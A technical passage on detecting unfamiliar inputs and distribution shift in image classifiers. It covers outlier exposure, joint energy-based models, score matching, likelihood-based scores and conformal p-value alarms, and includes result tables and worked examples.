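Outliers help most when they resemble the inputs the system will later receive. Li and colleagues tested this with a small network that classified pictures as keyboards, porcupines or outliers, where the outlier class contained cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the outlier class, since these resemble cups, but it was less reliable with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Similarly, pasting sofas and kites into street scenes might do little to help the road classifier detect a bicycle.

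They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, using other natural photographs as the outliers. Detection improved on most of the sets with new classes, but not on MNIST digits, which look nothing like photographs.

The same training made the network less accurate on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. The tests included noisy, blurred and foggy versions of CIFAR-10 images, and photographs of the same classes from other collections. Accuracy on these shifted images was over 10% lower than with ordinary training. A car trained this way might get better at noticing bicycles by day but worse at recognising pedestrians at dusk. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell too, whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues found almost no change on ordinary images, so the size of the drop probably depends on the outliers and the training procedure.

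The optimal solution for outlier exposure would not cause this loss of accuracy, because it makes the class probabilities more equal but leaves the same class on top. The loss must come from how a real network approximates the optimum. Perhaps the network learns to give nearly equal probabilities to anything that looks slightly unusual, and small errors then change which class comes first. Energy fine-tuning does not train the network to make the probabilities more equal, so it might reduce accuracy less, but Li and colleagues tested only outlier exposure.

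## Training the implied density: maximum likelihood and score matching

Training on outliers makes the energy score track a density ratio, but only relative to the outliers that the developers collected. Developers can also train the implied density on familiar inputs alone, by adding a loss term that fits the log-sum-exp L(x) to them. This restricts the shift freedom, because adding the same function of x to every logit can now change the loss. The two main methods are maximum likelihood and score matching. In the best-studied case, the trained density was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the same network's softmax confidence.

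### Maximum likelihood with generated samples

The joint energy-based model (JEM) of Grathwohl and colleagues keeps the structure of an ordinary classifier and trains it to maximise

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

Cross-entropy takes care of log p(y | x). The other term, log p(x), equals L(x) − log Z, and nobody can compute Z for images. Training needs only its gradient, though. Differentiating log Z with respect to the network's weights θ gives the average gradient of L over the model's own density, so

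∇θ log p(x) = ∇θ L(x) − average of ∇θ L(x′) over samples x′ from the model

Each update therefore raises L for real pictures and lowers it for pictures drawn from the model. Suppose the road classifier's implied density puts 20% of its probability on dusk pictures, although the training set has none. Adding a small amount a to every logit of every dusk picture would change the average log-likelihood by (0 − 0.2)a, so training pushes these logits down. Cross-entropy alone would leave them unchanged. But training can only make this correction if some of the pictures drawn from the model are dusk pictures.

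JEM draws its samples by Langevin dynamics, which starts from an image and repeatedly moves it uphill on L while adding noise:

x ← x + (α/2) ∇L(x) + Gaussian noise with variance α

With a suitable schedule of shrinking steps, the images eventually follow the model's density, but this can take a very long time. Cui and Han (2023), in *Learning Energy-based Model via Dual-MCMC Teaching*, point out that chains started from noise move slowly between the separate peaks of a density, so they train a second network to supply better starting points.

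JEM takes only 20 steps per training batch and uses much less noise than the formula requires. With α = 2, the noise should have a standard deviation of about 1.41, on pixel values between −1 and 1. Grathwohl and colleagues use 0.01, because noise that large would swamp the gradient. This makes the procedure closer to climbing the density than to sampling from it. To avoid starting over for every batch, JEM stores 10,000 generated images and continues from those, restarting from random pixels 5% of the time. As a side effect, recently started images on CIFAR-10 almost always looked like frogs, and old ones like cars.

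Each sampling step takes about as much compute as one training step of an ordinary classifier, so running 20 per training step multiplies the total training compute by roughly 20. After training, the energy score takes no more compute than before.

### How well JEM classifies and detects

JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 95.8% for an ordinary network of the same family. Most of this gap arose because Grathwohl and colleagues removed batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's activations using the other images in the batch. Without it, the ordinary network's accuracy was 93.6%. On CIFAR-100, JEM reached 72.2% and an ordinary network with the same architecture reached 74.2%, but JEM's confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly, while the ordinary network was badly overconfident.

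The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. The blended images are interpolations between CIFAR-10 images.

| Detection score | SVHN | Blended images | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glow, likelihood | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| JEM, likelihood | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, softmax confidence | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, softmax confidence | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

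JEM's likelihood is a real improvement over Glow's because it avoids the reversal that makes Glow useless on SVHN. Even after the extra training, though, it is a worse detector than JEM's own softmax confidence on all four datasets, and worse than an ordinary classifier's confidence on three.

JEM's likelihood separated uniform noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly, whereas its softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.41. JEM's sampler starts from uniform noise, so training probably has many chances to lower L in that part of the input space.

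The density also behaves in some ways like that of a flow. Among the images JEM generated for a given class, those with the highest density had a centred object on a white background, and those with the lowest had colourful, forest-like backgrounds. The 100 generated images with the highest density overall were all cars.

### Replicating JEM

Grathwohl and colleagues warned that JEM's training often diverges, which forced them to restart it with different settings. In a study comparing two samplers for JEM, Knopov (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two random seeds, using 40 sampling steps per batch. Accuracy was almost the same, at 92.88% and 92.45%, but the AUROC of the likelihood against SVHN was only 0.568 and 0.608, compared with the original 0.67.

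Those were the best values Knopov found for each run. At seven of the 14 checkpoints measured, the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning that SVHN digits tended to score as more familiar than CIFAR-10 photographs. In one run, the AUROC was 0.418 after 85 passes through the data, 0.568 after 105 and 0.497 after 115. Accuracy stayed between 92.1% and 92.9%, so a developer monitoring only accuracy would not have noticed the AUROC rising above 0.5 and falling back below it.

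Both runs then collapsed, as did two more with a different sampler. Within a single pass, the loss grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and in the two runs where Knopov's log covers the collapse, accuracy fell to between 12% and 24%. The likely trigger is a stored image with very high energy, which produces a very large gradient. Grathwohl and colleagues had seen the same problem and reported that neither clipping the gradients nor discarding such images solved it without harming the model.

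Knopov's two runs did somewhat better on a wider set of unfamiliar images, averaging an AUROC of 0.70 over five datasets. That is still a poor result given that each run took 27 to 31 hours on a data-centre GPU.

Researchers in 2026 have mostly looked for ways to avoid the sampler. *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) notes that JEM generates worse images than dedicated generators, and replaces the energy model with a flow that learns inputs and labels together. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) observes that JEMs have been tested almost exclusively on images. This gap matters because flow likelihoods work much better on tables of measurements than on pixels.

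### Score matching

Hyvärinen proposed score matching in 2005 as a way to fit an unnormalised density without drawing samples from it. The score function of a density is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the input (it is not a detection score). For the implied density,

∇ log p(x) = ∇L(x) − ∇ log Z = ∇L(x)

because Z is the same for every x. Score matching fits this gradient to the gradient of the true log-density, by minimising

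J = ½ × average over the data of ‖∇L(x) − ∇ log p_data(x)‖²

The true gradient is unknown, but an integration by parts removes it. Take one dimension, and write s(x) for the model's score function L′(x). Expanding the square gives ½s², a term that does not depend on the model, and a cross term. The cross term is minus the average of s(x) × p′_data(x)/p_data(x), and the density in the denominator cancels the one used for averaging:

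−∫ p_data s (p′_data / p_data) dx = −∫ s p′_data dx = ∫ s′ p_data dx

The last step assumes that s(x) p_data(x) vanishes at both ends of the range. What remains is

J = average over the data of [½ s(x)² + s′(x)] + constant

Everything inside the brackets can be computed from the model, and the average needs only training examples. For inputs with many dimensions, s² becomes ‖∇L‖², and s′ becomes the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the second derivatives of L with respect to each input number. The loss is low when L is flat at the data points and curves downwards around them.

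A small case shows that this recovers the right density. Let the data follow N(0, 1) and let the model be L(x) = −λ(x − m)²/2, with no normalising constant. Then s = −λ(x − m) and s′ = −λ, so

J = ½λ²(1 + m²) − λ + constant

The minimum is at m = 0 and λ = 1, which are the correct mean and inverse variance.

Score matching also determines most of what cross-entropy leaves open. If L already has the right gradient everywhere and someone adds g(x) to every logit, the loss rises by

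½ × average over the data of ‖∇g(x)‖²

This is zero only if g is constant within each region that contains data. Adding the same constant to the logits of every input does not change the implied density, because Z absorbs it. But if the data fall into separate regions, g can take a different constant value in each one and change only in the empty space between them, where the average has no weight.

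### Applying it to a classifier

A small colour image has 3,072 second derivatives, which are expensive to compute and to train through. A standard shortcut, Hutchinson's estimator, multiplies the Hessian by a random vector on both sides and averages the result, but it needs two backward passes through the network for each random vector. Srinivas and Fleuret found a cheaper estimate. Add Gaussian noise v with a small standard deviation σ to the input and expand a logit f to second order:

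f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · v + ½ vᵀHv

Averaged over v, the linear term vanishes and the quadratic term is ½σ² times the trace of H. The trace is therefore about

(2/σ²) × average of [f(x + v) − f(x)]

This needs one extra forward pass and no backward pass. The estimate is noisier than Hutchinson's, and more so where the gradient is large.

They made two further changes to get it to work. The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere, so they used a smooth substitute for the ReLU. They also penalised large values of the trace, because otherwise training can lower the loss without limit by placing an infinitely sharp spike of density on each training image.

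On CIFAR-100, score matching cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 78.01% to 72.20%, although a search over settings found better compromises. It improved the implied density in some respects. The ordinary network assigned higher density to images with added noise than to the clean images, and score matching reduced this tendency. Srinivas and Fleuret also generated images by adjusting inputs to raise each network's logits. A separate classifier correctly identified 59% of the images from the ordinary network and 73% of those from the score-matched one. For a network penalised only for large gradients, without the curvature term, the figure was 80%, and that network's own accuracy was 76.60%.

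They studied heatmaps that explain predictions and did not test the networks as detectors. Their results are therefore evidence that score matching can change the implied density with a moderate loss of accuracy, but not that this change helps to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

Denoising score matching avoids second derivatives altogether. Saremi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Energy Estimator Networks*, with Hyvärinen among the co-authors, use it to train a network with a single output, the energy E. The method adds Gaussian noise to a clean image x to get a noisy image ξ, and minimises

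‖x − (ξ − σ²∇E(ξ))‖²

The bracketed term is the network's estimate of the clean image. The best possible estimate is ξ plus σ² times the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, so a network that removes noise as well as possible has learned that gradient. However, the density it has learned is that of noisy images, which is a blurred version of the original density. Diffusion models train in much the same way, but most output the gradient directly and never compute an energy, which is why Grathwohl and colleagues doubted that such models would suit their purposes.

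### Separated regions

Suppose one density is an equal mixture of N(−10, 1) and N(10, 1), and another mixes the same two components 90 to 10. Because the components barely overlap, the score functions of the two mixtures differ by less than 10⁻⁵⁸ within three standard deviations of either centre. They differ noticeably only close to zero, and only about one sample in 10²¹ falls within half a unit of it.

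The score matching loss between the two mixtures is correspondingly tiny, at about 10⁻²¹. The KL divergence from the equal mixture to the other one is

0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

which maximum likelihood would easily pick up from a few dozen samples. *Graphical Models for Non-Negative Data Using Generalized Score Matching* (2018) states that the score matching loss reaches its minimum only at the true density. That is correct here too, but no realistic amount of data could locate the minimum. *Energy Discrepancies* (2023) calls this problem nearsightedness.

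For a detector, score matching can cause worse problems than a wrong mixing weight. Suppose all the familiar inputs follow N(−10, 1), and a model puts 1% of its probability there and 99% on N(10, 1), where there are no data. Its score matching loss is within about 10⁻²⁰ of the optimum, yet its density near 10 is 99 times as high as its density near the familiar inputs. Under maximum likelihood, the same mistake would increase the loss by log 100, or 4.6 nats per example. A detector has to compare the density at a bicycle with the density at ordinary traffic, and score matching barely constrains that comparison if the two are separated by a region with no data.

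Cross-entropy cannot fill the gap, because it compares logits between classes for the same picture, not between pictures. JEM's sampler has the same problem. A Langevin chain that starts near −10 would have to cross a region where the density is about 10⁻²² of its peak value, so in practice it would never reach 10. The number of samples near each peak therefore depends on where the chains started, not on the peaks' heights, which training is supposed to correct.

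Real networks are smooth functions with limited flexibility, so they won't necessarily make errors this extreme, but the loss does not prevent such errors.

### Noise at several scales

Adding noise to the data makes separated regions overlap. With noise of standard deviation 10, each component of the mixtures has a variance of 101. The region around x = 0 is no longer empty, and the score there is 0 for the equal mixture and about −0.08 for the 90/10 mixture, so it now reflects the mixing weights. Heavy noise also blurs detail, so one needs a range of noise levels, with heavy noise for learning the relative heights of distant regions and light noise for learning the local shape.

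An exact relation from Lyu (2009), cited by Saremi and colleagues, explains this. As one adds noise to two densities, the KL divergence between them shrinks at a rate proportional to their score matching loss at that noise level. Adding up the losses over all noise levels therefore recovers the whole KL divergence. In the example, nearly all of the 0.51 nats come from noise levels high enough to make the components overlap.

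*Energy Discrepancies* builds a training loss from this sum and proves that the loss approaches that of maximum likelihood as the largest noise variance t grows, with an error proportional to 1/t. The method needs neither Langevin sampling nor gradients with respect to the input. On images, however, the learned energy was low at the data and rose steeply everywhere else, and it failed to describe what lies between the training images. The paper's explanation is that real images occupy a thin sheet in pixel space and random noise nearly always points away from it, so noisy images carry little information about directions along the sheet. The paper therefore fits the energy in a lower-dimensional space.

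A network can also learn a separate score function at each noise level, but then the scores at different levels may be inconsistent. To make them consistent, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, train a network to output an energy that depends on both the noisy image and the noise level. One part of the loss fits the energy's gradient with respect to the image, as in denoising score matching, and the other fits its derivative with respect to the noise level.

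The derivative with respect to the noise level detects errors that ordinary score matching misses. At low noise, the energy of one region can be wrong by a constant without affecting the image gradient. At high noise the regions merge, so an error confined to one of them would change the image gradient. If the image gradient is correct at every noise level, the error must disappear as the noise increases, and where it does, the derivative with respect to the noise level is wrong. The same argument determines the overall constant, because data with enough noise added have nearly the same density as the noise itself, which is known. The resulting density is normalised without an integral over all images.

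Trained on 64×64 ImageNet images, this model matched the best known likelihoods. Guth and colleagues also trained two networks on non-overlapping subsets of the data and found that their log-probabilities were nearly identical. With JEM, by contrast, changing only the random seed could determine whether SVHN was classified as in-distribution. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) extends the method to noise that is stronger in some directions than others.

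It is now possible to learn a reproducible, normalised density for small natural images, but using it to detect shift remains difficult. Guth and colleagues find that the density of ordinary images varies greatly with their content, so a low value may only mean that an image has a lot of detail. Their model is also separate from the classifier, so a monitor that used it would require training and running a second model, as in Bishop's original proposal.

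*Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation* (2026) describes a design called EGC, which gives a classifier the noise level as an extra input and trains its logits both to classify and to generate by diffusion. The log-sum-exp of the logits at each noise level then serves as the log-density of the noisy data. But EGC requires a special network, which was a drawback for the paper because it aimed to reuse a conventional classifier, and would also be a drawback for a monitor.

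### The gradient norm as a detection score

Since score matching trains the slope of the density, one might use the slope itself to detect unfamiliar inputs. Grathwohl and colleagues proposed this for JEM, with the detection score

−‖∇ log p(x)‖

They call it approximate mass. They reason that the density should change rapidly around an input that has high density but lies outside the typical set, so the gradient there should be large.

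The score worked well on JEM, with AUROCs of 0.83 on SVHN, 0.78 on the blended images, 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.79 on CelebA, all higher than those of JEM's likelihood. Compared with JEM's softmax confidence, it was better on the blended images, equal on CelebA and worse on SVHN and CIFAR-100. The score's results on Glow were erratic, with AUROCs of 0.95 on SVHN but 0.27 on the blended images and 0.29 on CelebA.

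The reasoning fails for the example that motivates the typical set. For a normal distribution centred on a plain grey picture, the gradient has length ‖x − μ‖/σ². In 3,072 dimensions this is about 55/σ for an ordinary sample and exactly zero for the grey picture, so approximate mass ranks the grey picture as the most familiar even though it is far from typical. Tests on images with the same value at every pixel suggest that this can happen in practice. An earlier energy model, trained by similar sampling but without JEM's classification term, got an AUROC of 0.0 on these images, while JEM got 0.75. The gradient is also zero halfway between the two components of the equal mixture, where there are no data.

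Accurate gradients are hard to get from a density trained by maximum likelihood. *Learning Distances from Data with Normalizing Flows and Score Matching* (2024) reports that the gradients of a trained flow were too noisy to use, and instead uses score matching to learn them directly. Noisy gradients may partly explain Glow's erratic results.

In 2020, Mahmood, Oliva and Styner proposed multiscale score matching, a more careful version. It measures the length of the gradient at several noise levels and fits a simple density model to the lengths for ordinary images. Both unusually short and unusually long gradients then count against an image, so the plain grey picture no longer passes. But a few lengths don't describe an image completely. Under the same normal distribution, a picture in which every pixel is σ brighter than the centre has the same gradient length as an ordinary sample at every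 noise level.

For a classifier's implied density, computing the gradient norm also takes a backward pass for each input, whereas the energy score needs none.

### The link with adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a classifier robust to small, deliberate changes to its input. For each training image, it searches for the small change that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the changed image. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that this closely resembles JEM training. In both cases, a gradient-based search produces an artificial image that strongly activates one of the network's outputs, and training then weakens the network's response to that image.

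JEM was considerably more robust than an ordinary classifier, though often less so than networks trained specifically for robustness. The researchers also started from noise and changed the image until the network assigned a probability of over 90% to the class "car". The resulting image still looked like noise for the ordinary classifier, but contained recognisable parts of a car for JEM.

Srinivas and Fleuret also link adversarial training to score matching. A change of length ε to the input can raise the loss by about ε times the length of the loss's gradient, so adversarial training roughly penalises that length, while score matching penalises ½‖∇L‖². They conjecture that the two have similar effects but do not test this.

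Adversarial training on cross-entropy does not fit L(x) to the density of the data. Adding the same amount to all of an input's logits leaves the loss unchanged, and this holds for deliberately altered inputs too. A robust classifier may still have a more sensible energy score, since its logits change more smoothly.

To fit the density, the search has to act on the log-sum-exp itself. Knopov describes a recent method of this kind, DAT, which replaces noise-driven Langevin sampling with the bounded search used in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, DAT generated far more realistic images than the original JEM, with a Fréchet inception distance from real images of about 9, against 38.4 for JEM (lower is better). But a deterministic search does not draw samples in proportion to the density, so realistic images do not guarantee that the energies rank inputs correctly.

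### Comparing the training methods

*On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein et al., 2021) trains energy models in three ways and compares them with a flow and with the energy score of an ordinary classifier. The first method uses Langevin sampling, as in JEM but without labels. The second, sliced score matching, estimates the second derivatives with random vectors. The third, VERA, trains a second network to generate the samples.

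The researchers measured average precision, for which higher is better. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, random guessing scores about 50 and a completely reversed ranking scores about 31. They withheld one class from Segment and two from Sensorless, which are both tables of measurements.

| Method | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Segment, withheld class | Sensorless, withheld classes |
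| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 47.5 | 33.4 | 33.0 |
| Flow | 31.6 | 99.5 | 94.4 |
| Langevin sampling | 60.7 | 98.2 | 72.8 |
| Sliced score matching | 45.8 | 79.4 | 67.1 |
| VERA | 37.3 | 94.6 | 45.7 |

Training the density improved detection greatly on the tabular data, where the ordinary classifier's energy was close to useless, but a flow did even better. On SVHN, only Langevin sampling beat the classifier's energy, and its results varied too much between runs (a standard deviation of 24.6) for the lead to be reliable. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the ordinary classifier's energy was the best of the five methods. Score matching was the weakest of the three training methods overall, which is consistent with its difficulty with separated regions, though the study does not establish the cause.

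Elflein and colleagues then used labels in training by adding cross-entropy to the loss, as JEM does. Detection of natural unfamiliar inputs improved by about 30% on average, but the gain came mostly from clothing images and tabular data, and two of the three methods got worse on CIFAR-10. Labels also made artificial inputs such as noise harder to detect. When cross-entropy had a larger weight, the density grew exponentially in regions far from the data. Hein and colleagues had found the same behaviour in the confidence of ReLU networks.

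Changing the inputs to the density model helped more than changing its training. Fitting the energy models to a trained classifier's features instead of pixels raised average precision on natural unfamiliar images by about half for all three methods, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Forcing the network to compress its intermediate results also helped, by 15% to 20%. Kirichenko and colleagues had found the same for flows, so the difficulty seems to lie in modelling pixels rather than in any one way of fitting the density.

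### Likelihoods of features

A classifier's last layer can define a density over its features. Burapacheep and Li (2024) do this in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, with a score they call intrinsic likelihood (INK). They scale each feature vector z and each class's weight vector μₖ to length 1, so that both lie on the unit sphere, and use the logits μₖ · z/τ, where τ is a fixed temperature.

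They then assume that the features of each class follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a normal distribution for directions:

p(z | k) = C exp(μₖ · z/τ)

The constant C depends on τ and on the number of dimensions, but not on the class. If the K classes are equally common, the density of the features is

p(z) = (C/K) Σₖ exp(μₖ · z/τ)

so the log-sum-exp of the logits equals log p(z) plus a constant. On a sphere this density is always finite, which removes the problem of an infinite Z.

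On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained this way detected distribution shift much better than an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 with the usual scores. In the table, ASH is a method that prunes an ordinary network's activations before computing a score, and the far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

| Score | FPR95, far sets | AUROC, far sets | FPR95, NINCO | AUROC, NINCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
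| Softmax confidence | 51.45 | 85.25 | 56.87 | 79.95 |
| Energy | 38.39 | 89.92 | 60.58 | 79.70 |
| ASH | 19.52 | 94.54 | 52.99 | 83.44 |
| INK | 15.27 | 96.78 | 48.15 | 86.42 |

These are the best results for any energy-like score discussed so far, and computing the score takes well under a microsecond per image once the features are available. Burapacheep and Li attribute the results to the likelihood interpretation. There are reasons to doubt this explanation, but not the results themselves.

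The formula gives the exact density of an assumed mixture, but training still minimizes cross-entropy and does not fit that mixture to the features. With evenly spaced classes, cross-entropy is lowest when every feature vector coincides with its class's weight vector, whereas the assumed mixture would spread the feature vectors around it. Evenly spaced weight vectors also sum to zero, and whenever the weight vectors sum to zero, the log-sum-exp depends only on the class probabilities. INK would then be another measure of label uncertainty, computed on a network with better features.

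The main ImageNet comparison does not include softmax confidence on the same constrained network, which would help separate the effect of the score from that of the learned features. It does include two methods that also scale features to length 1 but detect unfamiliar inputs by their distance to stored training examples. Their average FPR95 on the far sets was 21.87 and 24.24. Much of the improvement over the ordinary energy score may therefore come from how the network learns its features, and a smaller part from the choice of score.

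## From a score to a runtime alarm

To turn a detection score with a good AUROC into an alarm, developers still have to choose a threshold, find out how often ordinary inputs will cross it, and decide what the system should do when an input does. They also need evidence that the alarm responds to the shifts that matter in deployment.

### Most alarms are false when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose a threshold passes 95% of ordinary inputs and catches 67% of unfamiliar ones, roughly the energy score's average result in Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. Suppose also that one input in a thousand is unfamiliar. A million inputs include 1,000 unfamiliar ones, and the system flags 670 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 ordinary inputs, or 49,950. About 1.3% of the 50,620 alarms are therefore real.

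In general, if a share π of inputs is unfamiliar, and the detector flags a share d of those and a share α of ordinary inputs, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)α)

A detector that caught every unfamiliar input at the same threshold would raise this share only to about 2%, because nearly all the alarms come from ordinary inputs. The false-alarm rate α has to fall, and lowering it means missing more unfamiliar inputs. How many more depends on the tails of the score distributions. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of 0.93, and stricter thresholds give these results per million inputs:

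| False-alarm rate | Unfamiliar inputs caught, of 1,000 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 670 | 49,950 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 405 | 9,990 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 157 | 999 | 14% |
| 0.01% | 51 | 100 | 34% |

Even at the strictest threshold, two thirds of the alarms are false, and the system misses about 95% of what it is meant to catch. Real scores may not be normally distributed, so developers have to measure these tails. FPR95 describes only the first row.

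At 30 frames per second, a 5% false-alarm rate gives the road camera 1.5 false alarms every second. Requiring three flagged frames in a row would cut the rate to 0.0125% if errors in successive frames were independent. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so false alarms will often occur in several consecutive frames.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If one input in twenty were unfamiliar, 41% of the alarms at the original threshold would be real. Developers rarely know before deployment how common unfamiliar inputs will be, and Hodge and colleagues call it an open challenge to estimate how often a system will leave its design conditions.

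### Controlling false alarms with conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a way to set thresholds that works with any detection score. The developers set aside n ordinary inputs that they did not use for training, called the calibration set. If a low score means unfamiliar, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

u(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score no higher than x) / (n + 1)

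Suppose the calibration set contains 999 daytime frames, and nine of them score no higher than a new frame. The new frame's p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. If the new frame is also ordinary, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. A system that flags frames with p-values of 0.01 or less will therefore flag 1% of ordinary frames. The p-value makes a raw energy such as −5.02 interpretable without requiring the partition function.

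The p-value is not the probability that the input is ordinary, because that probability also depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, while a developer usually has just one. The true false-alarm rate for a particular set follows a beta distribution. With 100 calibration inputs and a target of 10%, the true rate exceeds 15% about one time in twenty. With 1,600 inputs and a target of 1%, it exceeds 1.5% about 3% of the time. For n inputs and a target rate α, the relative spread is roughly 1/√(nα), so keeping a 0.1% rate typically within a tenth of its target takes about 100,000 calibration inputs. The inputs must be independent, and 100,000 consecutive frames from one drive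 would contain much less information.

Bates and colleagues offer a stronger version, which raises the p-values so that the false-alarm rate is controlled at every threshold at once for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, one form of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The system therefore flags fewer inputs, including fewer unfamiliar ones.

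Developers may care more about the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate for a batch of m inputs. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most rα/m, and flags the inputs with the r smallest p-values. Conformal p-values are not independent, because they share a calibration set, but Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below α on average.

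Controlling the false discovery rate addresses the base-rate problem, but often by flagging nothing. For example, ten of 10,000 frames might contain bicycles, with a target of 10% false discoveries. With 1,000 calibration frames, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so the procedure raises no alarm unless at least 100 frames reach that minimum. The ten bicycle frames are too few to trigger an alarm on their own, however unusual their scores. With enough calibration data they could, but only if they scored lower than almost every ordinary frame.

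These guarantees don't cover how many unfamiliar inputs the system catches. A random score would also produce valid p-values, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it would catch only 1% of the bicycles. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves, under a weak condition, that for any single score, some shifted distributions leave the score's distribution unchanged. A test based on that score flags these shifted inputs exactly as often as ordinary ones. One such shift would replace some of the cats with airplanes that have identical logits.

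The false-alarm guarantee no longer holds when the distribution of ordinary inputs changes. For example, a threshold calibrated on daytime frames does not guarantee the false-alarm rate at night, even if the classifier still labels every pedestrian correctly.

### Detecting a shift in a stream

A gradual shift, such as dirt building up on a lens, may show only when many scores are combined. One way to test for it is to combine the p-values of many frames with Fisher's test, the standard method, but this assumes that the p-values are independent. They are not, because they share a calibration set, and an unlucky set makes them all too low. Bates and colleagues calculate that, for large samples, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5% when there are three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs. They also derive a correction.

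The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the two sets of scores directly. For each value s, it takes the share of recent scores at or below s and the share of reference scores at or below s. The test statistic is the largest gap between these shares:

D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

The twenty ordinary frames from the first section scored 11, 12 and so on up to 30, and the alarm threshold is 12. Ten new frames score 12, 13 and so on up to 21, so each passes. But all ten new frames score 21 or below, compared with only 11 of the 20 ordinary frames, so the gap is D = 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. With samples this small, this gap could be chance. With 100 scores in each sample, chance would produce a gap above about 0.19 in only 5% of comparisons, so 0.45 would be strong evidence of a shift.

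The test is poor at detecting rare inputs. A single bicycle in a window of 100 frames can change the recent share by at most 0.01. If a tenth of the inputs come from a new source, the expected gap is at most 0.1, even if their scores are completely different from the rest. Each sample needs about 370 scores for the test to detect a gap of that size.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of detecting a shift between two sets of images. They altered the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. They then ran statistical tests on the raw pixels, on several compressed versions of the images, and on the outputs of an ordinary classifier.

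The best method overall used the classifier's softmax probabilities. It ran a KS test on each class's probability separately and reported a shift if the smallest p-value was below 0.05/K, where K is the number of classes. Dividing by K corrects for running K tests, each of which could raise a false alarm. The table shows how often this method detected a shift.

| Shift | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
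| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All shifts | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Small shifts | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Large shifts | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| 10% of images altered | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 100% of images altered | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Tests on raw pixels detected 36% of shifts with 100 images and 72% with 10,000. Tests on the classifier's outputs did better, although those outputs discard most of the image and the offset common to all the logits. Label uncertainty is weak evidence of shift for a single input, but it is useful when averaged over hundreds.

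With enough data, the tests also detect differences that don't matter. They detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to come from the same distribution. Rabanser and colleagues traced this partly to the digit 6, which leans slightly further to the right in the training set. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on the opposite range. The tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not drop.

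To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, they trained a second network to distinguish old images from new ones, then checked the original classifier's predictions on only the images the second network most confidently classified as new. If the original classifier did badly on these, they treated the shift as harmful. This needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than checking the whole sample. Their datasets were already labeled, but in a deployed system someone would have to label the images being checked.

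### Estimating accuracy without labels

In *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation*, Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024) use energy to estimate a classifier's accuracy on a new, unlabelled batch. They distort labelled images in many ways and to different degrees, for example with artificial fog. For each distorted set, they measure the classifier's accuracy and summarise the energies as one number. They then fit a straight line relating the two across all the sets, and use it to estimate accuracy on a new batch from that batch's energy summary.

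Their summary, the meta-distribution energy (MDE), simplifies to

log Σᵢ exp(E(xᵢ)) − average of E(xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the N inputs in the batch. Adding the same constant to every energy leaves it unchanged, so it measures how much the energies vary, rather than how high they are. Two inputs with energies of −5 and −5 give 0.69, while two with energies of −8 and −2 give 3.00, although both pairs average −5. The MDE also grows with batch size, because identical energies always give log N, so batches should be of equal size.

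The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of the accuracy estimates on new collections of images and sentence pairs. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Summary of the batch | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | Multi-NLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average softmax confidence | 8.61 | 10.90 | 16.08 |
| Average energy | 2.88 | 3.23 | 7.23 |
| MDE | 1.78 | 2.15 | 5.76 |

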